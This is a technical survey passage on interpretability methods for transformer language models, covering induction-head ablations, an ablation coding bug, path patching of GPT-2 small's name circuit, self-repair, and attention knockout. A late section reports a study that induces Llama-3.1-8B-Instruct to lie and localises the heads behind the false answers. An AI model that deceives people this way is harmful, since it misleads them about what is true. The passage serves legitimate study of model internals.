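In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to make better predictions later in the same text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, measured in nats. Early in training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed.

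One-layer models did not show the sudden improvement in in-context learning that deeper models showed during training. But they did when Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which supplies what a previous-token head would otherwise provide. The improvement coincides with the formation of induction heads, but this timing alone could have another cause, since models may be learning to combine layers in many ways at that point.

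Ablations give more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues zeroed the output of one head at a time in models with up to six layers. In models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They consider the ablations only suggestive for models with feed-forward layers, and they ran none on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

These ablations kept every attention pattern as it was in the normal run. This makes them a poor test of previous-token heads, which matter mainly because they change where the induction head attends. Removing a previous-token head while freezing the later patterns leaves that contribution in place.

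Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested larger models on few-shot tasks, where the prompt contains solved examples. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. They took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. In another test, they kept the high-scoring heads and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing gives about 50%.

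| Model and share of heads | Full model | Induction heads ablated | Induction attention blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 1% | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, 3% | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, 1% | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, 3% | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |

Blocking the attention did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in Llama, and more in InternLM2. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on their induction pattern. But blocking also makes a head take more information from other tokens, which may be why it can do more damage than removal. In the letter tasks, the blocks covered only labels, line breaks and colons. The result shows that these heads need access to such tokens, but heads that find earlier labels by a rule other than induction would fail in the same way.

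Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, are responsible for most few-shot learning. The output of these heads contains a compact representation of the task, such as translating a word. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples and inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. A head scores highly if this raises the probability of the right answer.

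In seven of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. But heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated, so ablating a larger set of induction heads also removes many function-vector heads. They therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

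By contrast, the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. In the smallest models, including GPT-2 small, neither kind clearly mattered more than random heads. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Crosbie and Shutova also didn't leave function-vector heads intact, so some of the effect they found may come from heads that do both jobs. Their tasks used arbitrary patterns and labels, and may depend more on matching earlier examples than Yin and Steinhardt's language tasks do.

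The evidence is stronger for literal copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three models trained on ordinary text and tested them on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect.

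Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models 500 random words and then repeated one from the middle. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the word that had originally followed the repeated one had a probability of 0.0042 with one induction head removed and 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads raised this probability in seven of the eight models they tested. Random removal therefore has its own effect, and the size of the effect of removing induction heads is hard to judge without that comparison.

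The induction scores that Bajaj and colleagues used to rank the heads look suspicious, though. They report an average of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more on a similar test.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

All these experiments assume that the code removes the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for GPT-2 small and found that it did not remove the intended head.

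Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a weighted sum of value vectors with 64 entries. The software places these sums side by side in a list of 768 numbers, $z = [z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(12)}]$, and multiplies the list by one large output matrix. That matrix consists of 12 blocks, one for each head, so

$$\text{layer output} = z\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Each block has 64 rows and 768 columns, so every head can add to all 768 entries of the layer's output. To remove head $h$, the code has to set $z^{(h)}$ to zero before the multiplication. This deletes one term of the sum and leaves the other 11 unchanged.

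The faulty program zeroed 64 entries after the multiplication. But entry $k$ of the output is a sum over all the heads:

$$\text{output}_k = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z^{(h)} \cdot W_{O,\,k}^{(h)}$$

Here $W_{O,\,k}^{(h)}$ is column $k$ of the block for head $h$. Zeroing 64 of the 768 output entries removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves the target head's contribution to the other 704 unchanged.

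An invented layer with two heads shows the difference. Head A produces the number 2, and its row of the output matrix is (1, 4). Head B produces 3, and its row is (5, 1).

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of head A | 2 | 8 |
| Contribution of head B | 15 | 3 |
| Normal output | 17 | 11 |
| Output with head A removed correctly | 15 | 3 |
| Output with the first entry zeroed | 0 | 11 |

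The faulty version keeps most of head A's contribution and deletes most of head B's.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, so the correct next word is the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct word. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057 and differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head. This difference is more than twice the average effect of correctly removing a random head, which was 0.029 nats on a separate set of prompts.

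The two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. This is weaker evidence than the correlation, because two random sets of five heads from 144 would also share none about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap.

The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty code runs normally and changes the model's predictions. Huang tested the corrected program on a small model to make sure it zeroed only the requested head's numbers and that the original output returned afterwards. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also zeroes the heads before the output matrix.

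### What the corrected ablation found

For comparison, Huang also tested GPT-2 small on adding two numbers between 1 and 20. The model got 0.0% of the sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, so an ablation could lower its accuracy substantially there, but only by making the model rank another word above the correct one.

Log-probability can reveal changes that are too small to alter the model's top answer. In the copying task, the correct word's average log-probability was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%. A drop of 0.4 nats would reduce this to about 29%, but a correct word such as "lamp" could still be the top answer at that probability.

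The heads with the largest effects were 0.0, 0.7, 1.3, 11.0 and 0.10. Picking the top five of the 144 heads favours those that happened to have large effects on the prompts used to choose them, so Huang chose the heads on 100 prompts and measured their effects on another 100. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average.

For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets that matched the number of chosen heads in each layer but excluded the chosen heads.

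| Heads | Average effect on new prompts (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The first range is a 95% confidence interval, and the others cover the middle 90% of the sets. None of the 2,000 control sets had as large an effect as the five chosen heads. This is strong evidence that these heads matter for the task and that their layers alone don't explain the effect.

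It is much less clear whether these heads matter specifically for copying. Removing them worsened the model's predictions by about 0.273 nats on sums it couldn't do anyway, and by only 0.139 nats more on copying. Random sets of heads matched or exceeded that difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

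A high p-value doesn't prove that the heads do the same thing in both tasks. Arithmetic is also an awkward comparison, because a change in the log-probability of a wrong answer might reflect a general effect, such as a change in how likely the model is to predict any number. A task that GPT-2 small can do without copying would be a better control. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads clearly passed the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 nats and a p-value of 0.001.

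### Heads that matter and heads that copy

Huang's list, made by removing heads one at a time, contains none of the main known induction and previous-token heads. This suggests that removing heads individually does not reveal the copying mechanism.

| Role according to *Interpretability in the Wild* | Heads | In Huang's top five? |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | No |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | No |
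| Induction, with a less clear pattern | 5.8, 5.9 | No |
| Earlier copy of the same token | 0.1, 3.0 | No |
| Earlier copy, with a less clear pattern | 0.10 | Yes |

Even head 0.10 is a doubtful match. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that it attends strongly to the current token, and to an earlier copy when the token is a repeated name. The head didn't stand out on repeated random tokens.

Head 5.5 may still be an induction head despite this mismatch. Its attention pattern and its contribution to the next token are separate evidence that it is one. GPT-2 small has several induction heads, which may be redundant, and later components may compensate if one is missing. Because Huang lists only the top five heads, heads 5.5 and 4.11 could still have substantial effects.

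Huang's measurements may still be right despite the mismatch. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where their output can influence every later layer. Removing one could make the model worse at recognising words in general, which would hurt copying along with other tasks. The loss on arithmetic fits this explanation. The mismatch is evidence against the idea that copying depends mainly on any single well-known induction head, at least in these short prompts.

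Removing redundant heads together is a better test than removing them one at a time. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped heads by how closely the residual stream directions that one head writes to match those that another reads from. One group contained all five induction heads that Wang identified, and ablating the whole group removed 94.7% of the model's in-context copying. But the group also included heads with other known functions, so the induction heads may not account for all of the loss.

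### What to put in the head's place

Huang replaced each head's output with zeros, so part of the 0.412 nats could come from giving later layers unnatural input. The problem is greatest for a head that adds nearly the same vector on every text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that always adds 100. Later layers adapt to this constant during training, so removing it can greatly harm the model's performance even though it carries no information about the text.

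*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference texts and the variation around that average. For example, if one entry of the output averages 100, and is 103 on the text under study and 97 on another text, its variation is 3 on the first and −3 on the second.

| Replacement | New value | What the ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The average and the variation |
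| Mean | 100 | The variation |
| Resample (output on another text) | 97 | The variation, with another text's put in its place |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because they keep the model's activations closer to their usual values. These ablations also preserve what the reference texts have in common, so a researcher can isolate the information that differs between them.

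The choice of reference texts can therefore affect the result. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over ordinary English passages, so their ablation could also remove information about the format of a few-shot prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their task prompts, which would preserve whatever those prompts have in common. This difference probably isn't the main reason for their different conclusions, because Yin and Steinhardt found the same pattern with zero ablation.

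Replacing a head's output with its average can also be unnatural. If the output is 5 on half the texts and −5 on the rest, the average is 0, a value the head never produces. Resampling avoids this by using the head's real output from another text, but that output may contradict everything else the model has computed from the current text. A large effect could then come from both the information removed and the misleading information added.

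Replacing a head's output with zeros sometimes has much the same effect as replacing it with its average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were important for school maths problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads. But the two methods may not agree for the first-layer heads in GPT-2 small, which might add a large constant. Huang names mean ablation as a natural check but didn't run it. If the effect of ablating head 0.0 nearly disappeared with mean ablation, the model would need the head's usual output but hardly anything in it that varies with the text.

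### From mattering to doing

Even with the best replacement value, ablation mainly shows that a component matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes this causal relevance from the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs. The same drop in performance can fit several accounts of that operation. To choose between them, researchers should state the proposed operation and predict where its effects will appear, what will change later in the model, and what will stay the same.

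If a head in Huang's task is an induction head, removing it should lower the probability of the repeated words but hardly affect the first four words, which have nothing to copy. Changing the fourth word in the original list should change which word the head promotes. Disrupting the previous-token heads should move the induction head's attention away from that word. A head that supports word recognition in general would fail these tests, even if removing it hurt copying more. Huang says that the five heads have a replicated effect on copying but doesn't claim that they compute induction.

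In a comment accompanying the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes experiments that test the role of heads in very small, two-layer models by replacing their attention with idealised versions. When a previous-token head attended only to the previous token, the model recovered 99% of the performance that it lost when the head was removed. An induction head that attended only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Allowing it to match the last two tokens as well added another 10 percentage points. Because the proposed patterns recovered most of the lost performance, these results support the mechanism claim much better than a drop after ablation does.

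Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested the whole two-head account in a model with two layers and no feed-forward layers. They fed the real text through only the routes that the account treats as important, and a different text through the rest. An account would score 100% if this left the loss on every token unchanged, while treating the induction heads as irrelevant would score 0%. The two-head account scored 28.2%, which rose to 48.6% when they also let the induction heads use what other first-layer heads add about the relevant tokens. The two-head mechanism is therefore real, but even in this two-layer model the induction heads use a good deal of information that it leaves out.

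## Choosing the right name: activation patching in GPT-2 small

Induction heads copy text that has already appeared. Many tasks also require a model to choose between those words, which takes several kinds of head working in sequence. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced one such sequence of heads through GPT-2 small. One of its test sentences begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the next word should be "Mary". A simple rule gives the answer: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

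GPT-2 small is good at this. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences. The right name had an average probability of only 49%, since words such as "the" can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it counts an answer as right only if the name has a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

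### Copying one activation at a time

Activation patching needs two texts that match token for token but call for different answers. A researcher could pair the sentence above with the corrupted text "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and save its activations, such as the output of every head.
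2. Run the model on the corrupted text and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the corrupted text again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one.
4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat the third step for each of the other heads.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* normalises the result, so that it gives the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

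$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original text and −3.5 on the corrupted one. A patch that raises it from −3.5 to 0 has an effect of 0.5. A patch that lowers it to −4.2 has an effect of −0.1, which means the head's output on the original text works against the right answer.

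Patching in the other direction copies an activation from the corrupted run into the original one and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares the two directions on an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron recovers the answer but restoring the head does not, because the neuron still lacks information about "Peace". The neuron's restored activation already includes the results of all the earlier steps, so a successful restoration doesn't show that the neuron produces the answer on its own.

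### Following a single route

Ordinary patching also doesn't show how a head affects the output. A head may raise the logit of "Mary" directly, or it may change what a later head does. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to separate these cases by measuring a head's effect on one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream, or the queries, keys or values of some later heads.

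The method takes four runs. The first two save the activations on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". In the third, the model processes the original sentence again, with the head under study set to its output from the second run and every other head frozen at its output from the first. The feed-forward layers recompute. This run shows what the receiver would get if that head changed and no other head reacted. In the fourth run, the researcher gives the receiver this altered input, lets everything after it recompute, and measures the logit difference.

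For example, suppose head A affects the output only by changing head B. Ordinary patching of A has a large effect. Path patching from A to the final residual stream has none, because B is frozen, while path patching from A to B's queries recovers the effect. The term "direct" is slightly loose, since the path may still pass through feed-forward layers.

### What each kind of head does

The team worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes. One class is the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, whose output the induction heads use. The table shows the other six classes. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, which is "John" in the example.

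| Heads | Strongest attention | What the pattern suggests | What the interventions showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token (0.1, 3.0) | From the second "John" to the first | The head detects a repeated word | Its output tells later heads where the first "John" is |
| Induction (5.5, 6.9) | From the second "John" to "went" | The model will repeat "went" | Its output also locates the first "John" |
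| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | From "to" to the second "John" | The answer is "John" | It turns later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | From "to" to "Mary" | The answer is "Mary" | It raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | From "to" to "Mary" | The answer is "Mary" | It lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover (eight heads) | Varies | No single function | It contributes more when the name movers are missing |

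The name movers come closest to what a reader of heatmaps would expect. On average they give "Mary" 59% of their attention from the last position, and the more attention a name gets, the more they raise its logit. The team also tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name early in the model, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test doesn't use the attention weights, so it is separate evidence of what the heads do with the tokens they attend to.

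The negative name movers attend to the same name but push its logit down. When the team reversed the sign of these heads' output, the heads scored 98% on the copying test, against 12% for an average head. An attention heatmap can't show whether a head raises or lowers the logit, because the sign comes from the value and output matrices. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern of head 10.7 would conclude that it helps the model predict "Mary", but path patching shows that the model would favour "Mary" more strongly without the head's direct contribution.

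It is odd that training would produce heads that make a correct answer less likely. The team speculated that these heads hedge against confident mistakes, which incur a high loss in training. Later work by McDougall and colleagues, as summarised in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), found that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If the negative name movers do this too, they respond to the model's prediction as well as to the text.

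### Heads that redirect other heads

The S-inhibition heads give the second "John" about half of their attention (0.51 on average), although "John" is the wrong answer. Path patching showed that they affect the answer mainly through the name movers' queries. When the team replaced the four heads' contribution to those queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore affect the answer mostly by changing where the name movers attend.

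To find out what information these heads send, the team then copied the heads' outputs from altered sentences into the run on the original. Some altered sentences contained different names, while others changed which of the first two positions held the repeated name. The table shows the resulting logit difference, where a negative value means the model prefers "John".

| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
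|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position is enough to make the model choose the wrong name, while reversing only the name is not. The team summarised the results as

$$LD \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. So the heads mostly send a pointer, meaning "avoid that position", and to a lesser extent the name itself. The pointer seems to record how far apart the two occurrences of "John" are. Copying outputs from sentences with a longer opening, but the same distance between the two names, left the logit difference almost unchanged.

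The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with altered positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. This use of an induction head is unexpected because, in repeated text, its attention to "went" would help the model predict "went" next. Here, a later head uses its output to locate "John", so the same attention pattern can serve different functions. The team left open how an induction head encodes the position.

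*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses the same chain to check a method for splitting a model's activations into meaningful parts. One test swaps the names, so that the induction heads pass on the position of the right name and the name movers avoid it.

If the model avoids repeated names, as this account claims, it should choose the wrong name more often when "Mary" is repeated as well as "John". Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. The team admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the heads. The result still supports the proposed mechanism better than the heatmaps do,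 because the prediction could have failed.

### Ablating the name movers

The team removed the three name movers' contribution by replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name sentences, which preserve the grammar but carry no information about the right name. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected if these heads supply most of the preference for "Mary".

Path patching after the ablation showed that other heads had taken over. Several heads with small positive effects had become the main contributors. The negative name movers also worked less strongly against "Mary", and head 10.7 even began to work in its favour. The team picked out eight heads that now had a direct effect above 2% and called them backup name movers. Four have attention patterns much like those of the name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and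 one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

"Backup" may be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text when no heads are disabled. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, these heads began moving names. This suggests that several layers contain heads that can move names, and that the earlier ones usually do it first and remove the signal that would have activated the later ones.

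### Self-repair in other models

The team suspected that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still contribute to it in GPT-2.

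On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. In one example, ablating layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

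Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with what happens to that logit when the head is ablated:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model compensated for more than it had lost, and its prediction improved.

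Part of this has nothing to do with other heads taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that measures its size. A useful head usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number makes everything else larger. If no later component changes, the effect on the logit is

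$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where $S'$ is the size after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as rough because they had to limit extreme values. Zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly.

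Individual neurons account for another part. Some normally counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in a layer often made up for at least 10% of the removed head's effect. The neurons involved varied by prompt, though. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

### Three explanations for one small effect

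Self-repair makes a small ablation effect ambiguous. In the following invented cases, ablating a head always lowers the logit difference by 0.8.

| Case | Head normally adds | Later component normally adds | Later component adds after ablation | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor head | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Head with a backup | 2.0 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Head with a counterweight | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

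If there is a backup, the ablation correctly shows how much the model depends on the head, but it understates what the head contributed in the normal run. If there is a counterweight, the head does contribute 2.0, but another component cancels most of it even in the intact model. The ablation result alone can't distinguish these two cases from a head that contributes little. Measuring the head's direct effect rules out that third case, and measuring the later component before and after the ablation separates the other two. In the name task, both kinds of repair happen at once: the backup heads start raising the correct name's score, and the negative heads stop lowering it.

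Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is always the release of a counterweight. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, and in each one they found one or two neurons responsible for a little over half of the verdict. They then measured how the contribution $E$ of later parts of the network changed with the strength λ of that signal:

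$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two other values fairly well. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

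A straight line is good evidence against an emergency mechanism that switches on only once the damage passes some threshold. But a negative slope alone doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a backup. In the table above, the counterweight follows $E = -1.2\lambda$ and the backup follows $E = 1.2 - 1.2\lambda$. Both have a slope of −1.2, but only the counterweight opposes the answer in the normal run. Ahmad and colleagues show such opposition for a leading example in each of the four larger models, so their account probably fits those well. It is less certain that their account explains every case, especially since three of the ten heads in the name circuit didn't fit.

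They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

A search can often find the important heads despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so a head that loses 70% of its apparent effect may still stand out. The search is more likely to miss borderline heads, and heads in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete. The name movers are one example, and a search that only ablated them together would have missed them.

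### How the settings change the result

Patching can only reveal components that respond to a difference between the two texts. The choice of corrupted text therefore decides which part of the mechanism shows up. For the original "Mary and John … John", where the answer is the first name, the main options are:

| Corrupted text | Answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John, second name | The answer and its position |
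| John and Mary … Mary | John, first name | The answer only |
| John and Mary … John | Mary, second name | The position only |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

A head that sends only a position would show no effect under the second option, even if the head is important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends narrow changes like the first three for exploring what a head tracks, and broad ones like the last for checking a finished account.

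Another common way to corrupt a text is to add random noise to the vector of a key word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared this with swapping the name, changing only the second "John" in both cases. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results using the probability of the right name as the measure.

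| Heads | Detected with a swapped name | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Duplicate-token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The two methods miss different parts of the circuit. When the experiment changed the first two names instead of the second "John", nearly every variant found all three name movers.

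Noise also seems to disrupt the heads themselves. After a name swap, the name movers behave normally and attend to the other name, but with noise they split their attention, giving 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers all of the original logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. This is a good reason to prefer swaps when a suitable replacement word exists.

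The choice of measure matters because the right name had a probability of only 0.03 after the swap, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the 0.027 threshold for detecting a harmful head. Both negative name movers were easy to detect when the measure was the logit difference.

The logit difference also has a weakness. After a swap, the model is confident in the wrong name, so any patch that damages the model in general and makes its output more even will raise the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore advises checking the two logits separately and comparing several measures.

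These results are weaker evidence against the name circuit than they might appear, because the heads detected under the different settings all belonged to the original circuit. A poor choice of settings mainly caused researchers to miss heads, not to find spurious ones. But finding no effect from a head with one corrupted text and one measure is weak evidence that the head is irrelevant.

### Testing the circuit as a whole

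*Interpretability in the Wild* also tested all 26 heads together. It replaced every other head's output with an average and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A table in the appendix implies a lower figure for the same circuit, a logit difference of 2.62, or 74% of the full model's.

Neither figure reliably measures how good the explanation is. A smaller circuit, with 13 heads and none of the negative or backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit was off by 0.46. Leaving out heads that hurt the answer can offset leaving out heads that help it. The score can also exceed 100%. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one kind of ambiguous sentence scored 3.48, where 1 means it matched the full model.

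*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examined the name circuit among others and found that small, reasonable changes in the ablation method often produce significantly different scores. One alternative is to compare the circuit's probabilities for all tokens with the full model's, so that heads with opposite effects can't cancel out unnoticed, but this also counts differences unrelated to choosing a name.

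A harder test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and see whether the two still behave alike. The 26-head circuit passed when the team removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when the team searched for the combinations that made the two differ most, they found one that left the logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit evidently leaves out other ways the full model can find the name.

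The account also explains little about the feed-forward layers. Removing any one of them other than the first did little harm, but removing them all gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, with a difference of −1.1. So the circuit is a better explanation of how information about the names moves between positions than of what the model does with it at each position.

### Patching heads in a larger model

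The same methods work in much larger models, though they usually give a less detailed account of each head. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge statements true or false, instructing it either to be honest or to lie. They averaged each head's activations over the lying prompts, copied the average into a run with an honest prompt, and measured how the logits of "True" and "False" changed.

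Most heads had little or no effect, but a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. Patching the strongest heads together reproduced most of the change in the model's answers, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Random heads from the same middle layers would be a stricter control.

The patched heads also changed how the model represented truth. In the normal lying run, the direction in the residual stream that separates true from false statements gradually rotates until it is nearly reversed. Patching the strongest heads into the honest run produced much of this rotation along with the false answers. Yang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the rotation causes the lie, since the heads could produce both separately. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to block the rotation while leaving the heads' other effects in place, much as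 path patching isolates a single route in GPT-2 small.

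## Recalling a fact: attention knockout in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

In the name task, the answer is already in the prompt and the heads only have to choose it. The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" doesn't contain the answer, "Apple", so it has to come from the model's parameters. The model must also combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation, "is owned by", at the last position, where it predicts the next token.

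Only the attention layers move information between positions, so blocking attention at different depths can show when each piece of information arrives. Mor Geva used this method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* with three colleagues, including Bastings and Filippova, who had earlier criticized attention heatmaps.

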